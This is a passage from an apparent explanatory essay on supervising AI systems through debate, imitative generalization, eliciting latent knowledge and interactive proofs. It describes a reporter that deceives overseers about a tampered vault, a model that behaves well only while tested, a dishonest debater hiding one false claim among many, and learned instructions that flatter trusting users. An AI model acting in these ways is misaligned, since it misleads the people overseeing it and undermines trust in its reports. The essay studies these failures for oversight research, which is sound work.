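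In their main theorem, which is broader, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems a debate can settle when the judge inspects only O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most some fixed multiple of log *n*, are exactly those in the class PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a hint, which can be polynomially long but must be the same for all inputs of a given length. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out, gate by gate, how the judge would reach a verdict on it, and the judge checks only the one gate that Bob disputes.

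The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and see the whole input, so the honest one always finds the bad gate. It also assumes that everyone knows the circuit in advance and that the judge can fetch any bit of the input or the debate without error. It puts no limit on the length of the debate. For the training run above, Alice would have to write 3.8 × 10²⁹ bits, far more than any data center could store, although a debater who answers questions about single gates on request might avoid this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems debaters with limited computing power, questions about human values, and whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

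So a judge with one lifetime can, in theory, supervise a computation over 1,670 lifetimes of text, provided someone has a trustworthy copy of the data for lookups. The 102 bits show that training produces the model's answer, but the answer could still be false.

### Replacing the data with a summary

Christiano proposed *learning the prior* as a way to give the judge better reasons. Barnes worked on it with him at OpenAI and explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The aim is to get the answers a person would give after learning from all the data, without anyone having to read it all.

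Write *D* for a set of questions *x* with known answers *y*, and *D*′ for the new questions that matter. *Z* is a text that a person can read, such as a set of instructions or a list of facts about the world. The procedure goes as follows:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for *Z* are before seeing any data. A model learns to predict these judgments, which gives Prior(*Z*).
2. People look at single examples and judge how likely an answer *y* is to a question *x* if *Z* is true. Another model learns to predict these judgments, which gives *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*).
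3. A search finds the *Z* with the highest value of log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*), where the sum runs over every example in *D*. As the search moves to new candidates, people judge those too, and the two models keep training.
4. People take the winning *Z* and use it to answer a random sample of questions from *D*′.
5. A final model learns from those answers and handles the rest of *D*′.

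The sum in step 3 is Bayes' theorem in logarithms, so a perfect search would find the text that a careful Bayesian with human starting assumptions would consider most probable. Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time. People can also judge which of two candidates is more plausible, which is easier than giving a probability.

The procedure uses machine learning only to imitate people on questions of the kind they have already judged. A person reading *Z* decides how lessons from *D* carry over to *D*′. In ordinary training, this depends on the network's own biases, which can differ from human assumptions in ways that nobody notices until the new questions arrive.

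Barnes illustrates the difference with photographs of dogs. Every husky in *D* stands on snow, but some huskies in *D*′ stand on grass. One candidate for *Z* is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Another is that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half has many white pixels. Both fit *D* equally well, and a neural network may well learn the white-pixel rule, even though people find it absurd.

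The following numbers are invented. Suppose people give the wolf description a prior probability of one in a thousand and the white-pixel rule one in a billion. The natural logarithms of these are −6.9 and −20.7. If *D* has 200 photos and both rules give each photo's correct label a probability of 0.95, the data add −10.3 to each logarithm. The wolf description's total is 13.8 higher, which makes it a million times as probable.

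| Photos in *D* | Probability of the correct label (wolf description, white pixels) | Score of the wolf description | Score of the white-pixel rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95, 0.95 | −17.2 | −31.0 |
| 200 | 0.95, 0.99 | −17.2 | −22.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.95, 0.99 | −58.2 | −30.8 |

The other rows change one detail. White pixels are easier to recognize than a resemblance to a wolf, so a person using the white-pixel rule might label the photos in *D* more reliably, at 0.99 instead of 0.95. The human prior outweighs this advantage with 200 photos but not with 1,000, where the search picks the white-pixel rule, which will fail on grass. This happens because the effect of the prior is fixed, while the advantage from predicting better grows with every example. Human common sense therefore protects against a bad rule that predicts as well as the good one, but with enough data it doesn't protect against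 a bad rule that predicts slightly better. A few photos of huskies on grass in *D* would help more than a stronger prior.

### Why the summary may also be too long to read

The same trade-off determines how long *Z* gets. Suppose that adding a sentence to *Z* lowers log Prior(*Z*) by 70, because a more detailed text is less likely to be entirely true. The sentence is still worth adding if it raises the total log probability of the data by more than 70, which it could do by making about 735 words of the corpus 10% more likely each. With a corpus of 11.7 trillion words, an enormous number of such sentences can be worth adding, on subjects ranging from shipping routes to the spelling habits of particular newspapers.

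The size of the trained model gives another rough estimate of the length. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the largest Llama 3 model take up 810 gigabytes. At six bytes per word, English text of that size would contain 135 billion words, or about 19 lifetimes of reading. That is much less than 1,670 lifetimes, but still too much for a human judge to read.

Text can also be a poor way to record what a model knows. Barnes imagines a blind person labeling the dog photos. Written instructions would have to explain how to go through an image pixel by pixel, calculate where the edges are, and work up to ears and tails. She suggests using an annotated neural network as *Z* instead. Its notes might identify neuron 327 as a dog-ear detector and the last neuron as a husky detector. The blind person could then run the network and reason from "pointy ears, fluffy coat, tail" without following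 the calculations. But a network with a false note, such as a snow detector marked as a husky detector, would predict the labels in *D* just as well. People would have to notice that nothing about the ears or coat affects this "husky detector" and give the annotated network a low prior.

When *Z* is very long, Barnes hopes that amplification or debate can help a person use it. Two debaters could argue over what *Z* implies for one question and quote the relevant passages, and the judge would read only those passages. The judge again delegates most of the reading, but now reads statements about the world, which can serve as reasons, instead of training examples or gates. The plausibility of *Z* would also have to be debated, because *Z* is too long for anyone to assess directly.

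### Whether understanding costs more than training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, raised a different objection in its 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond. People watch the vault through cameras, which a clever thief could tamper with. The developers train part of the system, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and they want its answers to reflect the system's own knowledge. But if people supply the correct answers for training by watching the video, a reporter that gives whatever answer a person would conclude from the video will do just as well in training as one that uses the system's knowledge.

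To tell the two apart, the developers need examples in which the video misleads people but somebody understands the trick well enough to know the truth. ARC therefore considered using AI assistants, trained by debate or amplification, to help people learn what the system has learned. The assistants would speed up the work of proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results, which the report calls "doing science". ARC assumed for the sake of argument that the assistants would be honest and competent.

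*Eliciting latent knowledge* argues that even then, gradient descent may be more efficient than science. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction improves the predictions, whether or not a person could make sense of the change. Scientists make changes they understand, and there is no obvious reason why the two processes should need the same amount of computation to acquire the same knowledge. The paper considers it very plausible that training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold would take much less computation than training a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.

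This defeats the plan because ARC was looking for a *competitive* method, one that uses only a little more computation than training the system without any safeguards. If the people and their assistants reach that limit before they understand everything the system knows, the reporter can still mislead them about the rest. ARC next suggested imitative generalization because it would search directly for the beliefs that best help people predict, instead of waiting for scientists to find them. ARC calls it even more speculative than the other proposals and asks whether those beliefs would still include familiar concepts such as "diamond".

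ARC presents the objection as plausible but unproven. It looks for the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if there is one plausible story in which the proposal fails. ARC allows that someone might still show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, and that either process could be more efficient for a given kind of knowledge. For example, ARC thinks science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up if an AI system discovered a deeper layer of physics.

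One reply is that the objection concerns competitiveness, not possibility. The owner of a very valuable diamond might pay for five training runs instead of one. With a larger budget, the developers could keep improving the assistants until people caught up, or let debates choose the vault's actions, so that nobody has to extract knowledge from a system trained some other way. This reply is weaker for an AI company whose rivals skip the extra runs. And although removing the budget limit removes ARC's counterexample, it does not prove that people with unlimited help would eventually think of every idea that a trained network uses.

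The two sides mean different things by "in principle". The objection depends on a strict sense, in which the judge and the helpers together can use only about as much computation as training did. The reply requires only that the process finish in a feasible time, which allows a thousand times more computation. Debate about the steps of training meets the strict standard but only reproduces the model's answer. Finding reasons that a person can assess takes additional computation, and nobody has a good estimate of how much.

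### Recent attempts to learn in readable text

Several research teams have built methods that learn from data by writing text. Imitative generalization was not their stated goal, but the methods give some idea of how hard it is to search for *Z*.

*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) describes the method closest to Bayes' theorem. A language model makes predictions by following a hypothesis written in plain language, and another call to a language model revises the hypothesis after seeing the errors. A single run of this process is unreliable. In 15 separate runs on the same simple regression problem, the average squared error ranged from 1.08 to 48.30. The method therefore keeps a population of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict well.

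In one test, the hidden rule labeled a number 1 if its digits added up to an even number. The weighted population reached 100% accuracy in every trial. Five independent runs that voted with equal weight averaged 67.2%, because the runs with wrong rules outvoted those with the right one.

However, nobody can inspect this method's equivalent of Prior(*Z*). The prior consists of whatever hypotheses the language model tends to write, and Zhang and colleagues never calculate it for a particular hypothesis because that would be intractable. When they decide whether to accept a revision, they compare only how well the old and new versions predict. If the language model proposed both husky rules, this comparison would give the wolf description no advantage over the white-pixel rule.

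In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll compared ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights to earn more reward, with a method in which a language model rewrites the instructions and leaves the weights alone. All three of their test settings had flawed rewards. In one, simulated users asked about mistaken or speculative ideas, and the reward favored agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice in the past. The rewritten instructions openly told the model to check the user's history, debunk the idea for users skeptical of AI advice, and confirm it for users who trusted AI advice. A person can read and edit these instructions, and removing the objectionable parts usually reduced the bad behavior while keeping much of the legitimate improvement.

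But in two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Part of the gap closed when the rewriting model was given examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning. This fits ARC's worry that changing weights can be more efficient than finding an explanation, although Biddulph and Carroll expect better methods to narrow the difference. They also found that the instructions may omit a bad habit the model already had. A *Z* for human readers has to include what the model already knows or does, which a text written for a model can leave out.

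Part of the difficulty is technical, because gradient descent needs quantities that it can change by tiny amounts, and words cannot be changed that way. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) offers a partial way around the problem. It studies *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In the standard demonstration, researchers tell a model that it loves cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. Another copy of the model may start to prefer cats too after training on those numbers. A judge could read all 10,000 sequences and find nothing about cats in them.

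Hu and colleagues looked for the text that makes the numbers most likely when a model receives it as instructions. This is the sum in step 3 without the prior. They proved that, under mild conditions and with enough data, the original instructions are the single best answer. To find them, they first used gradient descent to fit a sequence of 128 vectors to replace the instructions. They then asked the model to repeat its instructions in words and built up the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predicted the numbers.

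The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven standard methods never did. It also improved prediction about three-quarters as much as the original instructions did. Gradient descent can therefore help find a readable summary, at least when the data come from a few simple sentences.

The summary still depends on the model that reads it. The sentence about cats makes the sequences more likely only because the same model wrote the sequences, and its network links cats to certain numbers in ways that nobody can describe. A person who assumed that whoever wrote the numbers loved cats would not predict the next number any better. If people supplied *P*(*y* | *x*, *Z*), as Christiano and Barnes intended, adding the sentence to *Z* would therefore not improve the predictions, and the human prior would count against including it.

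## Data the judge cannot obtain

A debate about a huge archive works only if the judge can look up the disputed letter in a trustworthy copy. The judge has no such copy of much of the data that AI systems learn from. The owner may keep the data private, somebody may have deleted them after training, or nobody may have recorded them.

### Private, deleted and unrecorded data

Private data still exist, but their owner restricts who can see them. They include users' conversations with a chatbot, hospital records, and archives that a publisher has licensed to one AI company. A judge who works for the developer can often look up an entry, unless a privacy rule or the license forbids it. A judge outside the company, such as a government institute assessing a safety case or a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic model, usually can't. Private data are the mildest problem for the reduction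 argument because the developer or the data's owner could grant the judge access.

Even a judge who works inside the company cannot consult data that have been deleted. Suppose a boiler manufacturer trains a model on a year of customer-support chats and then erases the chats, as its privacy policy requires. The model may have learned that one type of boiler tends to fail in hard frost, and memorized that a particular customer complained on March 3. Nobody at the company can now look up the evidence for either claim.

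Some data was never recorded. An AI agent that learns by trying things on live websites might leave a log of its clicks and rewards, but the log would not contain the state of the websites' servers, which determined what each click did. A robot that learns to pick fruit may adjust its weights after every grasp and discard the sensor readings. The reduction argument covers systems that learn from their own actions only if someone keeps a complete log, and nobody has one in these cases.

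### How much developers disclose

Outside judges depend on what developers choose or have to reveal, which is usually little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their main models. Five of the indicators cover the training data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it from the published description. The companies averaged 15% on these five, their lowest score in any group of indicators. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored zero, and only IBM met all five.

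Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each scored one point, for disclosing the size of their data. At least 11 of the 13 companies therefore did not show that any outsider had direct access to their data. Companies scored somewhat higher for disclosing how they acquire data, averaging 31%, but only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

The average total score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of this drop may come from changes in scoring, since Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter. They think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. But IBM earned every available point for its data while other companies earned none, so Wan and colleagues also see secrecy as each company's choice.

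The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. An outside judge might learn from the summary that a company used shipping archives, but would still need the letter to settle a dispute about where a captain spent the spring of 1871.

### Why computing power cannot replace a missing fact

Suppose someone flips a fair coin 1,000 times and a model trains on the results, which the judge never sees. The model can say how flip 312 landed. The judge can run any program on everything he or she knows, for any number of steps and with any random numbers, and take the output as a guess. Nothing that goes into the program has any connection to the coin, so the guess has none either. If the program outputs heads with probability *q*, the guess is right with probability

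*q* × ½ + (1 − *q*) × ½ = ½

whatever *q* is. On average the judge gets 500 of the flips right, and the chance of getting all of them right is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

This is a simple case of a theorem called the data-processing inequality. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y*. For any computation *t*,

*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

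so processing *X* can never tell anyone more about *Y* than *X* already did. If *X* is what the judge knows and *Y* is the result of the flip, the right-hand side is zero. Partial evidence raises the limit but doesn't remove it. A judge with the notes of a careless witness, who wrote down the wrong result at random for a quarter of the flips, can be right 75% of the time, and no further analysis of the notes will improve on that.

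The reduction argument does work for some results that only look like coin flips. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits. Finzi and colleagues explain that the output of a strong generator looks random to any observer who lacks the seed and is limited to polynomial time. Suppose the 1,000 results came from a generator with a 128-bit seed, and the judge has seen the first 500. A judge with unlimited time could try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, find the one that produces those 500 results, and predict the rest. The same judge could not do this with a real coin, because its first 500 flips are independent of the other 500.

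### Two debaters and one coin

The judge could ask the model how the coin landed, but would need a reason to believe the answer. Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that a debate about a coin flip the judge has not seen is useless.

Alice says that flip 312 was heads and Bob says it was tails. If it was heads, Alice can describe the record truthfully, while Bob can change entry 312 and argue exactly as an honest debater would if the altered record were real. If it was tails, Bob can be truthful and Alice can alter the entry. The judge hears the same debate in both cases and must give the same verdict. Since heads and tails are equally likely, that verdict is right half the time. A longer debate doesn't help, and neither does questioning separate copies of a debater, because every copy can answer from the same altered record. Training on such verdicts rewards honest and dishonest debaters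 equally.

Larger questions about the flips have the same problem. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether more than half of the 1,000 flips were heads. A circuit of AND and OR gates can compute the answer from the flips, and *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, describes a debate that goes down such a circuit gate by gate. Bob claims that the circuit's output is 0. If the last gate is an AND, one of its inputs must then be 0, and Bob points to it. If that input comes from an OR gate, Alice, who says it is 1, must point to an input of that gate that is 1. They continue until they reach one of the circuit's original inputs, and the judge looks it up. The judge reads at most one bit more than the number of levels in the circuit. Here the original inputs are the flips, so the debate ends in a dispute about a single flip, which this judge can't settle.

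Questioning a single AI system has the same requirement. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, studied how a person could test an answer without seeing how the model reached it. In one of their examples, a conference organizer repeatedly picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and checks it against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one of them, 60 such checks will miss the conflict less than 5% of the time, whatever argument the model produces. The organizer doesn't need to see the model's reasoning because the records are open. Zhang and colleagues leave it to each application to supply checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and no such check exists for the coin.

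### Making information usable

The data-processing inequality describes an observer with unlimited computing power, so it is a poor guide to what real judges can learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the standard theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited time could decrypt them. But a person who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Decryption is only computation, so by the inequality it adds no information, but it lets the person read the plans.

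Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a set 𝒱 of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. For each rule *f*, they take the average of log 1/*f*[*x*](*y*), which is large when the rule gives a low probability to what actually happens. The smallest average that any rule in 𝒱 achieves is the observer's remaining uncertainty, *H*_𝒱. The usable information that *X* provides about *Y* is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces this uncertainty:

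*I*_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = *H*_𝒱(*Y* | ∅) − *H*_𝒱(*Y* | *X*)

Suppose an encrypted letter states whether a captain sailed north or south, and both are equally likely beforehand. Let 𝒱 contain the predictions open to people who read English but can't break codes. If they see nothing, written ∅, their uncertainty is one bit. It is still one bit if they see the encrypted letter, so the letter provides no usable information. If someone decrypts it for them, their uncertainty falls to zero and the letter provides one usable bit.

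This supports the reduction argument as long as the judge has the letter in some form. A judge holding the encrypted letter lacks only the computing power to read it, but if the letter burned before anyone copied it, there is nothing to decrypt. Xu and colleagues also prove that if *X* and *Y* are independent, the usable information is zero for every choice of 𝒱. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise states that processing creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

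### Training data as a hint

Complexity theory has its own way to represent facts that come from outside a computation. An *advice string* is a hint that comes with the input, like the one in PSPACE/poly, and it depends only on the input's length. The class P/poly contains the yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with such hints. In symbols, a problem *L* is in P/poly if there is a polynomial-time algorithm *A* and a hint λₙ for each length such that

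*A*(*x*, λₙ) = *L*(*x*) for every input *x* of length *n*

A hint can make an unsolvable problem easy, as a textbook example shows. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let a row of *n* ones stand for the question of whether program *n* ever stops running. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this for every program, however long the algorithm runs. With advice the problem is easy, because each length has only one question and a one-bit hint can give its answer.

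Training data are a more restricted kind of hint because they are randomly drawn examples, not written to suit the algorithm. Google Research's *Quantum Machine Learning and the Power of Data* defines BPP/samp as the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve with such examples. *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* (2024) proves that this class is strictly smaller than P/poly, so random examples are weaker than the best possible hint.

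They can still make a hard problem easy. Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, consider a quantum process that takes an input *x*, described by *p* numbers, and produces an average measurement *f*(*x*). If an ordinary computer could efficiently calculate *f*(*x*) for every such process without any data, quantum computers would be no more powerful than ordinary ones, which most researchers doubt. However, *f* always has the form

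*f*(*x*) = Σₖ Σₗ *B*ₖₗ *x*ₖ* *x*ₗ

where *x*ₖ* is the complex conjugate of *x*ₖ. Everything that matters about the process is in the *p*² coefficients *B*ₖₗ. Calculating them from a description of the process may be infeasible, but an ordinary learning program can estimate what it needs from measured examples. Huang and colleagues prove that with *N* examples the average error is at most a constant times √(*p*²/*N*). The number of examples needed for an error of ε therefore grows in proportion to *p*²/ε². For *p* = 100 and ε = 0.1, this ratio is one million.

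Data do not help this much with every quantum process. *Provable learning separation for predicting time-evolution of quantum many-body systems* (2026) describes a prediction task that quantum learners can do efficiently but ordinary learners cannot, assuming that some problems quantum computers can solve efficiently lie outside P/poly.

A judge with unlimited time could simulate the quantum process without the measurements, so they are a shortcut, as AlphaFold's protein structures might be. Advice strings can represent such a shortcut, but they can also represent a record of coin flips, which no calculation could replace. In both cases the theory assumes the advice is correct, but a judge who gets it from an AI system can't assume that.

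### Collecting the data again

A judge who cannot get the original data may be able to get equivalent new data. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures, and if those measurements were lost, a laboratory could repeat them. This works for any fact that can be found again by repeating an experiment.

Experiments can be expensive, but settling a dispute between two AI systems may require very few. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) study a learner that must choose the more accurate of two models without seeing how either works. Two rival provers help, and one of them is honest. The learner picks test cases and asks both provers what each model predicts and what the correct answer is. If the provers disagree about any of these values, the learner needs to check only one disputed value, however many test cases there are, and then trusts the prover that was right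 about it.

In a more demanding version, the learner still queries the correct answers only once and can tell apart two models that differ on very few cases. It finds those cases by a halving procedure like the one for the disputed sum. But if the provers can only query the models and know nothing else about them, the number of queries they need can grow exponentially with the length of the inputs.

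These savings depend on the learner choosing which case to measure. Suppose two models for reading medical scans give different answers for one patient in 1,000. A judge who can order a biopsy for one of those patients needs only that biopsy, while a judge who has to take patients as they come needs about 1,000. Canetti and colleagues prove that a learner who can't pick the cases needs at least about 1/η samples to choose a model whose error rate is within η of the better one's. In their proof, which resembles the argument about the coin, a cheating prover pretends that the worse model is perfect, and the learner can't refute this until a case turns up on which that model is wrong.

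### Testing the model on fresh cases

The judge might also test what the model learned without examining the training data. Goldwasser, who helped define knowledge in terms of computing power in the 1980s, worked on this problem with Rothblum and other colleagues in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). They imagine a client who buys a model from a company that claims to have trained it on plenty of good data. A proof that the company ran the training correctly would not reveal that the data were bad. They therefore let the client, or verifier, draw some fresh cases from the same source as the company, or prover. The two exchange messages, and the verifier either accepts a prediction rule or rejects the interaction. Any rule it accepts should have an error rate at most ε above that of the best rule in some agreed class. This must hold with high probability even if the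 prover is dishonest and has unlimited computing power.

Checking a proposed rule is easy if both sides know that some rule in the class makes no mistakes. The verifier counts the proposed rule's errors on fresh cases. This takes on the order of 1/ε² cases, where ε is the tolerated error rate, however complicated the rule is. Learning a rule takes at least on the order of *d*/ε cases, where *d*, the VC dimension, measures how rich the class is. With *d* = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, checking takes 10,000 cases and learning takes at least 100 million, up to constant factors.

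Usually no rule is perfect. Shafer's lecture slides *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026) give the example of a seller whose model is 80% accurate. The buyer can measure that accuracy but doesn't know whether it is excellent for this problem or whether an honest seller could have reached 95%. To find out, the buyer needs evidence about all the rules that the seller did not offer.

The prover can sometimes supply this evidence in a form that is easy to check. Suppose every rule in the class predicts that a patient is sick if one blood measurement is above some cut-off. The prover claims that 15% of all patients are sick with a measurement below 4, and another 15% are healthy with a measurement above 6. If both claims are true, every cut-off has an error rate of at least 15%, because a cut-off of 6 or less misclassifies the healthy group and a higher one misclassifies the sick group.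 The verifier can check both percentages with the same modest number of new patients, however much data the prover used. Goldwasser and colleagues call such evidence a certificate of loss.

They extend the idea to rules made of *d* separate cut-offs. The verifier tests whether the overall pattern of errors matches the prover's claims, which takes far fewer samples than checking each certificate separately. The guarantee is somewhat weaker, since the accepted rule may have up to twice the lowest possible error rate, plus ε. For another class of rules, however, they prove that checking takes about as many samples as learning.

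| Situation | Samples for learning | Samples for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Some rule in the class is perfect | *d*/ε | 1/ε² |
| Rules with *d* cut-offs | *d* | √*d* |
| Rules that are each wrong on half of the possible cases | *d* | *d* |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and its last two rows treat ε as fixed. In the last row, the correct label is always 1, but every rule in the class gives the label 0 to exactly half of the possible cases, so the best rule is the one whose mistakes fall on the rarest cases. Whatever the prover says, the verifier needs nearly as much data as a learner would to find out which cases are rare.

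A verifier may also be able to use data that is easier to get than the prover's. Learning some rules seems to require choosing particular cases and getting their labels, as a chemist does by making a new compound and testing it. Goldwasser and colleagues give a protocol for a broad family of such rules, including decision trees, that works when all inputs are equally likely. The verifier, which has only random samples, sends the prover a long list of cases to test, including some whose labels it already knows from those samples. The prover can't tell which cases these are, so any false label it reports might be caught.

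Later work has made this kind of checking possible for more problems. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, extended it from learned prediction rules to statistical algorithms more generally. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives further protocols for certain classes of yes-or-no functions, including some that let the verifier use fewer queries or samples.

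The judge has to be sure that the test cases are new to the model. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests, so an outside judge should use cases that arose after training or that nobody has published. Even then, the test measures only average accuracy. If a model is right about 99% of fresh cases, the judge has good reason to trust a typical answer but doesn't know which answers are wrong.

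### Facts that leave no trace

These remedies can replace only some of the evidence in the boiler manufacturer's deleted chats. Anyone with a boiler and a cold room can test whether that type fails in hard frost, because a pattern like that continues to produce evidence. But no experiment will show whether a certain customer complained on March 3, since that is a single event whose only record is gone.

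Patterns can also become impossible to check. If a fire destroyed the only direct evidence of how captains chose their routes in the 1870s, nobody could draw a fresh sample. Port registers or newspapers might still contain traces of those choices, and a judge could learn from them up to the limit set by the data-processing inequality. The coin flips may have left no traces.

A developer that has to delete data can keep a small random sample, hidden from the model, to check the model's later reports. Suppose the judge keeps 20 of the 1,000 flips and asks the model to report all 1,000. This works like the verifier's list with known labels, because the model can't tell which answers the judge will check. A model that misreports 100 flips has about a 12% chance of escaping detection, but one that misreports a single flip has a 98% chance. A hidden sample can show whether a model is generally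 reliable about the deleted records, but it will rarely settle a dispute about one of them.

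## Intuitions that cannot be broken into checkable steps

An experienced clinician may feel that a patient will be much worse by morning, and have no reason to offer except that such feelings have usually been right. A judge with every patient record, and enough time to study them all, might still be unable to say why the clinician expects this. In 2020, Christiano argued that AI systems could build up a lot of such knowledge, which he called *inaccessible*.

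In his sense, information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things people can check would also report it correctly. What Alice will say next is accessible because you can wait and listen, but what she is thinking may not be. A model that predicts her words well probably represents her thoughts in some form, but nothing in its training rewards describing them accurately. Rewarding plausible descriptions could produce a model that reports whatever its trainers want to hear, much like the reporter in the Alignment Research Center's vault.

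Christiano worried more about intuitions than about scientific theories, which also rest on successful predictions but are usually simple. Examples are the sense that some code will be hard to maintain or that one tower of cards is steadier than another. Someone defending such a judgment may be able to say only that it belongs to a large set of intuitions with a good record. Christiano thought amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own, because they would eventually encounter knowledge that they never produce. A month later, *Learning the prior* (2020) gave a concrete plan for changing how models generalize from data, though he later commented that the plan seemed "really hard".

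Refusing to use such knowledge also has a drawback. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, Christiano imagined an AI system that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and backs it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and permanently give up many of the things AI could do.

### A forecaster that nobody can explain

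*Towards formalizing universality* gives a detailed example of "alien" reasoning. A program forecasts whether the stock market will go up today. It looks for a square grid of numbers that obeys certain rules and picks the one with the largest determinant (a number that can be calculated from any square grid). The forecast is the entry in the top left corner. Suppose these forecasts are usually good.

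The other entries may also have a meaning. Each row might stand for a yes-or-no statement about the world, and the entry in row 3, column 7 for the chance that statements 3 and 7 are both true. The rules would then make sense. For example, if statement 3 is certainly true, the chance that both are true must equal the chance that statement 7 is true. But the rows have no labels, and the judge has no argument for why the largest determinant should give any information about the stock market.

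Christiano could give a partial argument for this method, but he didn't think a judge could count on having it. Finding the argument might be harder than finding the program, and a version people could understand might be much longer than the program. He also expected some good methods to have no clean argument behind them.

The judge would then have to learn from the program's success, and could easily learn that the corner entry forecasts the market well. To find out whether the other entries are also true, the judge has to look for a meaning for each row that makes the rules agree with known facts. If one set of meanings explains both the rules and the good forecasts, it may be more plausible than a separate explanation for each, which would give the judge some reason to believe the rest of the grid. Christiano hoped that finding these meanings would not be much harder than finding the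 program.

### When a good record is not enough

A track record is a good reason to trust some things. If the market program was right on 700 of the last 1,000 days, and the market still works the same way, the program will probably be right on about 70% of future days.

Rare failures are harder to rule out. In a comment on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a model that trains on *N* answers, then answers 10*N* more questions, and gives a catastrophic answer at random with probability 1/(10*N*). With *N* = 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that no such answer appears in training, and about a 63% chance that at least one appears in the next 100,000 answers. Christiano agreed that testing bounds only the average quality of the answers, and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

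The record is even weaker evidence if a system behaves well only to earn trust. *Notes on Learning the Prior* considers a model that can predict correctly but may stop doing so once it expects no further correction. More testing does not help if such a model would pass every test, just as an honest one would. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is of this kind and a 99% chance that it is honest. A million correct answers are equally likely from either kind, so by Bayes' theorem the chance is still 1% afterwards.

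The market program does not have this problem, because it calculates the same way whether or not anyone is checking. If a system can tell a test from real use, the judge needs other evidence, such as an argument for the particular answer.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate is supposed to draw out such arguments, but it can fail even when both debaters know the right answer. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer in which the honest debater could not find the fatal error, a difficulty called the obfuscated arguments problem.

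A calculation can show, for example, that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If an odd number *n* is prime, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can quickly run a test like this on a number hundreds of digits long, but finding the factors may be infeasible. The security of RSA encryption depends on that difference.

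Suppose the honest debater uses such a test to show that a huge number has factors. The dishonest debater replies that it has none, and supports this by claiming that there is no prime factor below *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims must be false, but if the honest debater could always say which, they could also factor the number. If the dishonest debater splits the claims further, almost every claim the judge looks at will be true.

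A dishonest debater can do something similar in logic with any false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that has about a 50% chance of being true, and claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Since *F* is false, exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, the false one is "if *A*, then *F*", and otherwise it is *A*. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, so ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

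Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard, so failing to find the bad step means little when finding it requires factoring. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because honest arguments could also be long and depend on every step. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to favor the honest side.

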